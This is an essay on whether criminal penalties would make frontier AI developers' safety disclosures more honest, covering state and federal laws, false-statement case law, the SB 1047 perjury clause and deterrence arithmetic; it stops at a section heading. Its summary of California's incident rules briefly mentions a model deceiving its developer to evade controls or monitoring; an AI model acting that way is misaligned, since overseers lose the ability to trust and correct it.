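# Do criminal penalties for false reporting make frontier AI labs' safety disclosures more honest?

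## What must frontier labs disclose, and what follows if they lie?

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current ability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. American lawmakers apply the term to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The labs run most of the tests on their models and see the results first, so governments depend largely on the labs' reports to learn how dangerous a model is. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. All three laws forbid false statements and enforce the ban with civil fines.

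In the United States, an executive who knowingly certifies false company accounts can go to prison, and so can a plant manager who falsifies a pollution report. Legislators could extend that penalty to false safety disclosures, meaning any false statement a developer makes to the public or a regulator about its models' risks, tests, safeguards, incidents or computing power. Whether this would make disclosures more honest depends in part on what developers must already disclose and what they already risk by lying.

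The state laws rely on self-reporting, so companies measure and report on their own conduct. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a guide to putting California's law into practice, describes an arrangement in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. The California statute itself provides little means of verification, and no clause in it empowers an agency to rerun a lab's test or order an audit.

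### What developers must publish or report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and served as the pattern for the other two laws. Its duties concern catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. It does not cover everyday failures such as biased or inaccurate answers.

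The longest document is the frontier AI framework, which sets out how the developer handles catastrophic risk. Only a "large" frontier developer, one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must have one. The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy. The developer must publish the framework on its website, follow it, review it at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days. But the developer writes the framework itself, and the legislature set no standard for how demanding it should be, so a vague framework may contain few commitments that the developer could breach.

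Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report when or before it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller company's report can be a short notice of the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer also summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report may form part of a "system card", a technical document about a new model that many labs already issue.

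Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The duty is narrower than the phrase "critical safety incident" suggests. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. One category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

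Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Only this one of the four disclosures deals mainly with models the public may never have seen.

Who reads a disclosure matters for its honesty, because readers who can compare a claim with other evidence may catch a false one. Customers, rivals and academics can read a framework or a transparency report and test the released model against it. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and outsiders will get only an anonymised annual digest of the incidents, starting in 2027. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify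 each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs in several details. Under its amending bill, developers send incident reports and internal-use summaries to an office within the Department of Financial Services. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The office can add reporting duties by rule. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

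Illinois followed with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, compares the law's duties with those in California and New York. SB 315 also sets a 72-hour limit, and the state's emergency management agency administers the law. It takes effect on the same day as New York's, but the framework duty does not begin until January 1, 2028. From that date, large developers must also pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires.

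### The ban on false statements in the three states

California and New York both prohibit frontier developers, in nearly identical words, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. "Materially" excludes errors that would not affect a reader's judgement. "Misleading" extends the ban to statements that are literally true but leave a false impression. The wording does not limit the ban to the required documents, so on its face it also covers a blog post, an interview or testimony to a legislature.

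A good-faith exception exempts any statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believes its model is safe, but on evidence no competent tester would accept, meets only the first condition. The civil ban therefore covers lies and also some careless statements that most criminal laws on false reporting would not cover.

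No frontier developer may make false statements about catastrophic risk, but in both states the Act's civil penalty applies only to large developers. In California the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. In New York a first violation can cost $1 million and each later one $3 million. Illinois sets the same amounts as New York and has its own good-faith exception. Because a developer needs $500 million in annual revenue to count as large, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A report with several false statements might bring several penalties, although the California chapter has no rule for counting them.

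New York also has a smaller penalty for false information in the statement of ownership and contact details that large developers must file. The office can fine them $1,000 for each day the information stays uncorrected, so the penalty covers failing to correct a falsehood as well as filing it.

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a broader 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had put developers' certifications under penalty of perjury. For a hearing on September 11, 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), listed the amendments that had narrowed the new bill "to address opposition concerns". They reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause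 actual harm and took assessments of internal use out of public view.

The exception is defensible on its own. Forecasts of catastrophic risk are uncertain, and a developer fined whenever an honest forecast turned out wrong would have reason to forecast as little as possible. The other changes are harder to defend as aids to honesty, because together they reduced the penalty for a false statement and removed two ways someone outside the company might have noticed one. The amendments left one way for insiders to report violations. A California developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who tell the Attorney General, on reasonable grounds, that it has broken the law. However, the amendments removed this protection for contractors.

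### The FRONTIER Act and the EU AI Act

A federal bill would replace much of this. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would keep the framework, the transparency report, incident reporting and the internal-use summaries, add annual audits, and send the confidential reports to a new Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce. A developer that redacted a published document would have to send that official the full version, which California does not require.

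Section 4(e) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's main rule on honesty, prohibits developers from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in a transparency report, on any subject the report must cover. The phrase "false impression" covers statements that are true but misleading. The rule is weaker than California's in two other respects. It applies only to transparency reports, not to frameworks, incident reports or interviews. It also requires knowledge, so a developer that makes a false statement through carelessness doesn't violate it. The bill repeats the good-faith exception, though a developer that knowingly conveys a falsehood will rarely be able to claim good faith.

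The fine could be much larger, up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. If a false report left online counts as a continuing violation, the fine could reach $30 million after thirty days. A developer would argue that it "made" the statement only once, on the day of publication, and section 4(e) does not settle the point. Under separate provisions, the very largest developers face the same daily maximum if they misrepresent or omit something material when responding to a licensed outside assessor.

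The bill's only prison penalty is for violating an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violated it, or wilfully directed others to violate it, would face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. But the Secretary would often depend on developers' own reports to learn that an order was needed. A lab that hid a danger could therefore prevent an order and face only civil fines under the bill, whereas executives who reported the danger and then defied the order could go to prison. General criminal statutes on fraud and on lying to federal agencies would still apply, but the bill itself creates no crime of false reporting.

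The bill would also displace the state rules. Section 9 would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it is meant to displace. If courts read the clause as the sponsors do, a narrow federal ban on false statements with a high fine would replace broader state bans with lower fines.

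By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats then won both chambers in November. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expected this to make strong AI legislation much more likely. On December 1 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, said she was revising the text. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) describes changes that include embedded access for independent evaluators at the largest labs, reports of near misses, and government power to order specific corrections. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it must be reintroduced.

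The European Union ties its fines to company size. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to its requests. The maximum is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Article 99 sets a lower maximum for misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. For most companies, that maximum is 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million. These too are administrative fines and don't involve a criminal conviction.

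| Law or bill | False statements covered | Fault required | Maximum civil or administrative fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Any on catastrophic risk or its management; framework compliance | None stated, but good faith plus reasonableness excuses | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk; framework compliance | Good-faith exception | $1 million, then $3 million |
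| FRONTIER Act (bill), section 4(e) | Transparency reports | Knowledge | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Information requested by the Commission | Intent or negligence | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Civil and criminal penalties

A civil penalty is a fine that a court or agency imposes without convicting anyone of a crime. In an American civil case, the government normally must show that its claims are more likely true than not. It may not need to show that anyone meant to deceive. The company, rather than an individual, usually pays the fine.

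A criminal penalty requires a conviction. The prosecutor must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in civil cases, and must usually also prove a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge that the statement was false. Defendants have protections that civil defendants lack, including a publicly funded lawyer if they face prison and cannot afford one. The penalty may be a fine, which for a company can be smaller than a civil one. Criminal law adds the stigma of a conviction, side effects such as the possible loss of government contracts, and, for individuals, possible imprisonment.

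Much of the argument for criminal penalties depends on that last addition. Shareholders bear the loss when a developer is fined, and the manager who approved the false statement may lose nothing, whereas a prison term falls on the manager personally. But the same change usually narrows the set of punishable statements. A California official can already seek a fine for a confident and unreasonable claim without proving that its author knew it was wrong. A prosecutor enforcing a typical false-reporting offence would have to prove to a jury that a particular person knew. A legislature can keep the civil ban and add a crime, so that careless claims remain punishable and only deliberate lies carry the heavier penalty.

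### Four parts of honesty

To make an honest safety disclosure, a developer should state only true facts, leave out nothing material, and state how uncertain its conclusions are. It should also have investigated thoroughly enough to know whether those conclusions are right.

Suppose a lab reports that a new model stayed below the lab's threshold for helping to make biological weapons. If the model crossed that threshold in the lab's own tests, the report is false. If the lab ran five tests and described only the four that went well, the report is incomplete, even if every sentence in it is true. If the score fell just below the threshold on a test too small to rule out a score just above it, stating the result without qualification hides the uncertainty. And if the testers spent only one afternoon on a version of the model that refused most of their questions, they could describe the result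 accurately and still know very little about what the model can do.

The existing laws cover these parts unevenly. All of them forbid material falsehoods in at least some disclosures. The ban on misleading statements covers omissions that distort what a developer did say, but not silence on a subject outside its listed duties. The false-statement rules of California, New York and the FRONTIER Act do not explicitly mention uncertainty, so a regulator would have to argue that an overconfident claim was misleading.

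The effort a developer puts into testing is the hardest thing to regulate through a rule about statements. A large developer must carry out the assessments its framework promises, but it decides what to promise. California's reasonableness condition gives a regulator some grounds to challenge weak testing, because a claim that a model is safe may be unreasonable if it rests on a weak test. A developer can avoid that challenge by truthfully reporting only that its tests found no dangerous capability.

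## What would prosecutors have to prove?

A developer that truthfully reports the result of a weak test runs little risk under the civil bans, and would usually run even less under a criminal law. American false-statement offences differ in wording, but prosecutors must typically prove beyond reasonable doubt that a person made a false statement, that the falsehood was material, and that the person knew the statement was false.

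The general federal false-statement law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, already makes it a crime to lie to the federal government, whether or not the speaker is under oath. The case for a new crime therefore depends on which dishonest disclosures section 1001 does not cover.

### The elements of section 1001

Under *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, a person can commit the offence by concealing a material fact through a "trick, scheme, or device", by making a materially false statement, or by using a document they know contains one. The maximum prison term is normally five years. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury*, a legal overview, gives the maximum fine as $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more. Without a provable gain or loss, a guilty company would pay at most $500,000 per count, half of California's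 maximum civil penalty.

A statement is material if it could naturally influence a decision by the agency that receives it. The prosecutor does not have to show that the agency believed it. A falsified score on a biological-weapons test would easily qualify because an official might act on it, but a wrong list of supported languages probably would not.

The knowledge element is the main thing separating crimes from mistakes. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false, or deliberately avoided finding out, and also knew that such conduct was unlawful. A head of safety who suspects that a results file contains bad news and leaves it unopened before signing the report could be convicted, but a colleague who forgot the file could not.

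Vague terms also make prosecution harder. Several appeals courts have held that an answer to a fundamentally ambiguous question cannot support a conviction, because nobody can knowingly give a false answer to a question with no settled meaning. If a lab reports that a model gives no "meaningful" help to a weapon-maker, a defendant could argue that the word has no agreed threshold. A regulator can weaken that defence by requiring developers to state the measure and cut-off they used.

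The Congressional Research Service notes that section 1001 has no safe harbour for people who withdraw a false statement. However, one appeals court overturned a conviction on materiality grounds in a case where the defendant had tried to correct the statement soon afterwards.

Prosecutors use the law regularly. TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 1001*, a page of federal enforcement data, lists 190 convictions for fiscal year 2026 as of March.

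### Federal reports, state filings and web pages

Section 1001 covers matters "within the jurisdiction" of a branch of the federal government, and an agency has jurisdiction when it has the power to exercise authority in a particular situation. A report to a federal AI office would almost certainly meet that test. Section 1001 would therefore cover the incident reports and internal-use summaries that the FRONTIER Act's own ban on false statements leaves out. The House text lets a developer postpone publishing a transparency report when it deploys a model confidentially for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary of Commerce has the report by then. A knowing lie in that unpublished report could also be a federal crime.

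Section 1001 is harder to apply to filings with a state, but federal courts have applied it to statements made to state or local bodies where federal money or regulation was involved. In *U.S. v. Wright* (1993), the 10th Circuit applied it to false drinking-water data submitted to meet a federal requirement, and held that a false statement need not go directly to the federal agency.

Courts have disagreed about whether lying on a claim for unemployment benefits is a federal crime. States run unemployment insurance, while the federal Department of Labor certifies the programmes and helps with administrative costs. In 1989 Judge Pregerson, writing for eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit, concluded that the Department's role was too limited to make lies on claims for state-funded benefits a federal crime. The Eleventh Circuit upheld a conviction over a claim in Georgia, and the Supreme Court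 declined to hear that case in 1991, with Justice White dissenting.

California is in the Ninth Circuit, and SB 53 creates state duties without federal funding, so a false incident report to the state's Office of Emergency Services would probably not violate section 1001. State criminal law may still cover some false reports. New York makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information, and the offence becomes a felony if the filer intends to defraud the state. On its face, that law covers a false incident report under the RAISE Act, although the Act's own penalties are civil.

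A web page is the weakest case for prosecutors, because a developer publishes it for everyone rather than sending it to an agency. *913. Department or Agency*, an archived entry in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors, describes a case in which New York removal firms made false affidavits on the city's forms. The federal government ultimately paid the moving expenses, and the court held that it was enough for a statement to be meant for use in a federal matter. Under another of the department's entries, *906. Jurisdictional Requirements Satisfied*, jurisdiction exists if the agency had power to act on the statement, if the act had an intended relationship with the federal government, or if the speaker aimed to induce government action. A system card written for customers does not clearly meet any of these tests, though one that a lab cites in a bid for a defence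 contract might. Prosecutors would have a much better argument if Congress made publication a federal duty and gave officials power to enforce it, as the FRONTIER Act would.

### Statements that are true but misleading

A careful company can mislead its readers without stating anything false. Two Supreme Court decisions limit criminal liability for doing so, although neither concerned section 1001.

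In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a literally true answer is not perjury under section 1621, the federal perjury statute, even if the witness meant to mislead. Samuel Bronston had testified under oath about foreign bank accounts during his company's bankruptcy proceedings. He truthfully denied having a Swiss account. A lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one, and Bronston answered that the company had once had an account in Zurich. That was true, but he had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him, and the Court reversed the conviction, saying the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

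The reasoning in *Bronston* fits a written safety report badly, because nobody cross-examines the report's author. Burger noted in a footnote that the law goes further in punishing selective truths in fraud cases, where the speaker usually "selects and arranges the representations". A developer writing a system card does the same. In another footnote, he considered a person who visited a shop fifty times but, when asked for the number, says five. Burger doubted that this answer was even technically true. If a regulator asked how many tests had shown a dangerous capability, and a lab said one when the number was five, the lab could hardly rely on *Bronston*.

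In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered section 1014, which prohibits false statements made to influence the federal deposit insurer's action on a loan. Patrick Thompson borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, the first for $110,000. After the bank failed, he told the insurer's loan servicer that he had borrowed $110,000. The lower courts upheld his conviction because his words were at least misleading. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning, because section 1014 prohibits only "false" statements and a misleading statement can be true. It sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether a jury could find his statement false in context.

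Context can make a literally true statement false. Justice Samuel Alito, concurring, imagined a child who has eaten all twelve cookies on a plate and tells her mother that she ate three. Her mother will understand her to mean only three, so the statement is false. But the government had agreed at oral argument that a surgeon who mentions having done a hundred operations, but not that 99 of the patients died, says something true but misleading. If a lab describes only its reassuring tests, its statement could be either false or merely misleading, depending on whether the wording implies that the list is complete.

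Section 1001 also generally requires a false statement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *912. Falsity*, but it covers half-truths when the speaker has a duty to tell the truth. Its concealment clause requires a legal duty to disclose the missing information. A precise reporting duty can therefore make an omission criminal without a new offence. The FRONTIER Act would require transparency reports to include information on each catastrophic risk assessment done under the developer's framework, and on its results. A prosecutor could point to that duty if a lab deliberately left out an assessment, whereas a loose duty to "summarize" testing would be much less useful.

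A narrow reading of a criminal statute can undo a conviction even when the evidence is strong. In 2026 the Seventh Circuit vacated the convictions of Anne Pramaggiore, former chief executive of the electricity company ComEd, and the lobbyist Michael McClain, citing recent Supreme Court rulings on bribery and false-statement laws. The judges nevertheless called the evidence "compelling" and left prosecutors free to retry the case (Meisner, 2026, *Feds free to retry ex-ComEd CEO, lobbyist in scheme to influence Madigan*).

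Congress could avoid the result in *Thompson* by criminalizing safety disclosures that are "false or misleading," a phrase it has used in other criminal statutes. Juries would then have to judge the impression a report leaves, which is less certain than whether a number is wrong. Honest executives would also find it harder to know in advance what might send them to prison.

### Opinions and securities law

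Many of the most important sentences in a safety report are opinions, such as a conclusion that a model's risk is acceptable. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a civil case about a share offering, the Supreme Court considered when an opinion is misleading. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if it leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would expect. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

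By analogy, a lab that tests a model for an afternoon and then says it believes the model is safe may mislead readers who assume it did more work. But *Omnicare* interpreted a securities statute that expressly covers misleading omissions. A prosecutor relying on section 1001's ban on false statements would normally need to show that the lab did not hold the opinion or that the sentence contained a false factual claim.

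Some securities law already applies to the main American labs. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are all listed companies, so they must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and their senior officers must certify them. The main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, also covers private share sales, so it applied to OpenAI and Anthropic even while both raised money only from private investors. It forbids half-truths as well as falsehoods, and a wilful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison. An executive who hides a dangerous test result to sell shares may therefore already be committing a far more serious offence than a violation of section 1001.

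The protection is incomplete because securities law exists for investors. The deception must be connected with the purchase or sale of securities and concern something a reasonable investor would consider important. A test result could alarm a biosecurity official but barely affect a company's value. Complete silence also does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements, as the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024).

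### The perjury clause in SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to making AI developers certify safety claims under penalty of perjury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the March version of the bill, SB 1047. Before training a very large model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability, such as enabling the use of weapons that cause mass casualties. If it could, it had to certify this "positive safety determination" under penalty of perjury and send it, with the basis for it, to a new state agency. If it could not, it had to adopt safeguards and submit a yearly certification of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

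Critics said the clause would send people to jail for mistakes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) recounts that the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", and that harm from a model or a wrong prediction about its performance would not be perjury either.

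Wiener was right about the law. Perjury in California requires a person to wilfully state as true something they know is false. The March bill also protected a developer that made an honest error in its determination, if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. An unreasonable determination was not protected, but it would still not have been perjury unless the developer knew it was false.

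The critics had a better argument about the determination developers had to swear to. It was a forecast about a model that did not yet exist, and even a finished model is hard to test fully. Brookings also reports a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could use perjury enforcement adversarially. After a disaster, such a prosecutor could search a lab's messages for employees' doubts and present them as proof that the signatory knew the statement was false. An innocent executive might be acquitted only after years of investigation and legal expense. Wiener's reply, about who could be guilty, did little to answer that fear.

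The best argument for the clause is that a deliberate lie about safeguards against mass deaths is at least as serious as a lie on a tax return, which Americans already sign under penalty of perjury. A signature makes one person responsible for asking questions, and the knowledge requirement protects a signatory who asks them honestly. But prosecutors rarely charge perjury, and win convictions even less often, because intent is hard to prove. The federal perjury statute also requires two witnesses to the falsehood, or one witness and corroborating evidence, so a lie can be harder to punish as perjury than under section 1001.

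Wiener removed the clause in August 2024. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, explains that "certifications" became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the Attorney General. The bill would create no new criminal liability, and existing California law on false documents would apply. Brookings thought the change might make little difference because perjury convictions are so rare.

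A narrower clause might have satisfied the better arguments on both sides by making an officer swear only to past facts, such as which tests the company ran and what scores the model received, and leaving forecasts to civil law. The FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, instead requires an outside assessor to certify that its report on a very large developer is accurate and omits nothing material. It does not require any executive of the developer to sign a similar statement.

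### Boeing and Mark Forkner

A prosecution can fail because it is hard to prove what one person knew, even after the company has admitted deception. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing had expanded the conditions in which MCAS could operate, but the pilots did not tell the FAA group that set training requirements, and the group left MCAS out of its report.

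Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the case. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, which was mostly compensation but included a criminal fine of $243.6 million. The Justice Department later found that the company had breached the agreement, and a judge rejected a negotiated guilty plea. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request, under a new settlement.

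The government also prosecuted Mark Forkner, the aircraft's chief technical pilot. In 2016 he had written to a colleague that he "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors argued that he had then learned the truth and kept it from the FAA. His lawyers answered that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change, and the word "unknowingly" helped his defense. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him on all four counts of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours.

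A charge under section 1001 might have succeeded despite the acquittal. Wire fraud also required a scheme to obtain money or property, in this case from Boeing's airline customers, and the jury gave no reasons. Still, an AI lab could divide its knowledge in much the same way. Researchers may run a test, a policy team may write it up, and an executive who has seen neither the data nor the code may sign the report. The company can be liable for a crime by an employee who acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But to convict the executive, the prosecutor must show what the executive personally knew.

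### The British model

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 reduces this problem by making a named manager responsible for checking. The Act applies to social media, search engines and some other online services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it and can send a company a formal notice requiring information. The company commits an offence if its answer is false in a material respect and it knew this or was reckless, meaning it took an unjustified risk of giving a false answer. Ignoring a notice is a separate offence, as is destroying or altering the information to keep it from Ofcom. An individual who gives false information can receive up to two years in prison.

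The notice may require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure compliance. If the company then gives a false answer, the manager also commits an offence if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the manager knew the answer was false, so a manager who signed without asking the researchers anything would have a poor defence.

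The same design could work for AI. A regulator could order a lab to list every biological-weapons test it ran on a model, with the scores, which is the kind of precise question the lawyer in *Bronston* failed to ask. But the regulator must know enough to ask, and the offences do not cover what a company publishes voluntarily. Even when the law allows a prison term, a regulator may not seek one. In October 2025, Ofcom imposed a civil fine of £20,000 on the message board 4chan for failing to answer information notices.

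An American regulator that wanted to copy the named-manager offence would have to consider President Donald Trump's executive order of May 9, 2025, on overcriminalization in federal regulations. The order discourages prosecution for regulatory offences unless the defendant knew, or can be presumed to have known, what the rule required and chose to disobey. It also says that agencies proposing rules with criminal penalties should identify those rules as criminal and specify the mental state required for each element. The order binds federal agencies but not Congress or the states. A crime limited to knowing lies would easily fit the order's policy, but an offence of failing to take reasonable steps would fit less well, especially if an agency tried to create it by rule.

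### One claim about biological weapons

Suppose a lab writes "our tests found no meaningful help with biological weapons" in a report to a federal AI office, under a law that requires it to disclose every such test and its result. If that statement were false, it would clearly be material. Whether making it is a crime depends on what the lab did and what the person who wrote it knew.

If the lab invented the result, the author has committed a crime under section 1001. The lab may have run no tests, or its tests may have shown that the model could guide a novice through difficult steps. Prosecutors could prove either with computer logs and messages. If the effect was small, the author might still argue that it was not "meaningful", but that would be hard if the model had crossed a threshold the lab set in advance.

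Suppose the lab ran five tests and the author left out the one where the model gave substantial help. A reader would take "our tests" to mean all of them, so the sentence is probably false in context, and therefore a crime. If the author had written that four tests found no meaningful help, the words would be true, and *Thompson* suggests that a false-statement charge would fail. The author could still be guilty of concealment, because the law in this example required disclosure of the fifth test. On an ordinary web page, where no such duty applies, the omission would normally be at most a civil violation, unless the lab was also deceiving investors.

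A lab can truthfully report that its tests found nothing even if its elicitation was weak, meaning that testers put little effort into getting the model to show its full ability. If they spent an afternoon on a version that refused most questions, reporting that they found nothing is not a crime, even if they suspected that a better test would have found something. The answer might change if the lab called its tests thorough, or wrote that "the model gives no meaningful help". That second statement is about the model, and a tester who chose a feeble test to avoid learning the truth may have deliberately avoided knowing that the statement was false. A well-advised lab would describe only what its tests found.

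An honest error is not a crime either. If a fault in the scoring software recorded dangerous answers as harmless, the report would contain a false statement, but its author would not have known it was false. A civil good-faith exception would also protect the lab if its checks had been reasonable. Once an engineer tells the author about the fault, the protection ends for any later report. Section 1001 imposes no general duty to correct the old report, but an author who knowingly repeats the false result in the next filing commits the offence.

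## When does a threatened penalty make honest reporting pay?

A lie can be profitable even when it is a crime. Economists often use an approach that Gary Becker set out in 1968, in which a potential offender weighs the gain from an offence against the size of the penalty and the chance of receiving it. The same comparison shows how large a penalty must be before a lab does better by reporting honestly.

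### The deterrence condition

A threatened penalty deters a lie when

d × c × S > G

Here d is the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the report is false, and c is the chance that a court or agency then imposes a penalty. S is the size of that penalty, and G is what the liar gains. The left side is the expected penalty, the average penalty per lie if many people told the same one.

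Suppose a lab's tests find a dangerous capability, and hiding the result saves a launch worth $200 million. Even if the lab is certain to be caught and fined California's maximum of $1 million, it keeps $199 million. If officials instead detect one such lie in five and penalize half of those, the chance of a penalty is one in ten. The expected penalty then falls to $100,000, and the fine would have to exceed $2 billion to deter the lie. These odds are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI labs.

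The larger fines in other laws give labs less reason to report honestly than their size suggests. If the FRONTIER Act's daily fines kept accruing, they would take 200 days to match the gain even if the penalty were certain, and 2,000 days if its chance were one in ten. A European fine of €300 million would be enough if it were certain, but at a one-in-ten chance its expected value is €30 million.

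In the formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) recounts Becker's argument that because detection is costly, a state should catch only some offenders and punish them more severely. Much of the theoretical appeal of criminal penalties is that a legislature can lengthen a sentence without hiring more inspectors. Whether real companies respond equally to harsher penalties and likelier detection is an empirical question.

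A smaller penalty can deter lying if detection also takes away the gain. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, model a proposer who needs a validator's approval and loses it if an audit exposes a false claim. Ignoring the cost of writing the report, lying is no longer profitable when d × (G + S) is at least G, where d is the chance of detection, G is the gain from lying and S is the penalty. If the chance of detection is even and detection always leads to the penalty, $200 million is enough to deter a lie worth $200 million, whereas a lab that kept its gain would need to face a $400 million penalty. If detection were certain, almost any fine would be enough. A regulator that checks reports before a launch can therefore deter lying with much smaller fines than one that checks afterwards, but California does not require official review before a launch.

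Bańka and Chudziak tested their scheme on two AI agents, a trader and a risk manager. Bad approvals stayed rare at every audit rate, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much the threat of detection contributed.

The condition also shows that a penalty is least likely to deter labs with the riskiest models. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies people who report their private circumstances to an official who can audit some of the reports. It finds that people tell the truth if an honest report would earn them more than a certain amount, and lie otherwise. Suppose a "low risk" report is worth $200 million to a lab, a "moderate risk" report $120 million and a "high risk" report $20 million. If officials audit a quarter of the low-risk reports and fine each liar they catch $400 million, falsely reporting low risk is worth $100 million on average.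 A lab with a moderate-risk model does better by admitting it, but a lab with a high-risk model does better by lying.

Das and colleagues also prove that, in their model, raising penalties or making audits cheaper never leaves the official worse off. But they assume that an audit always exposes a lie and that the penalty is at least as large as the payment the liar receives. The second assumption fails if the penalty is capped at $1 million and the lie is worth $200 million to the liar.

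### Fining the company or imprisoning the officer

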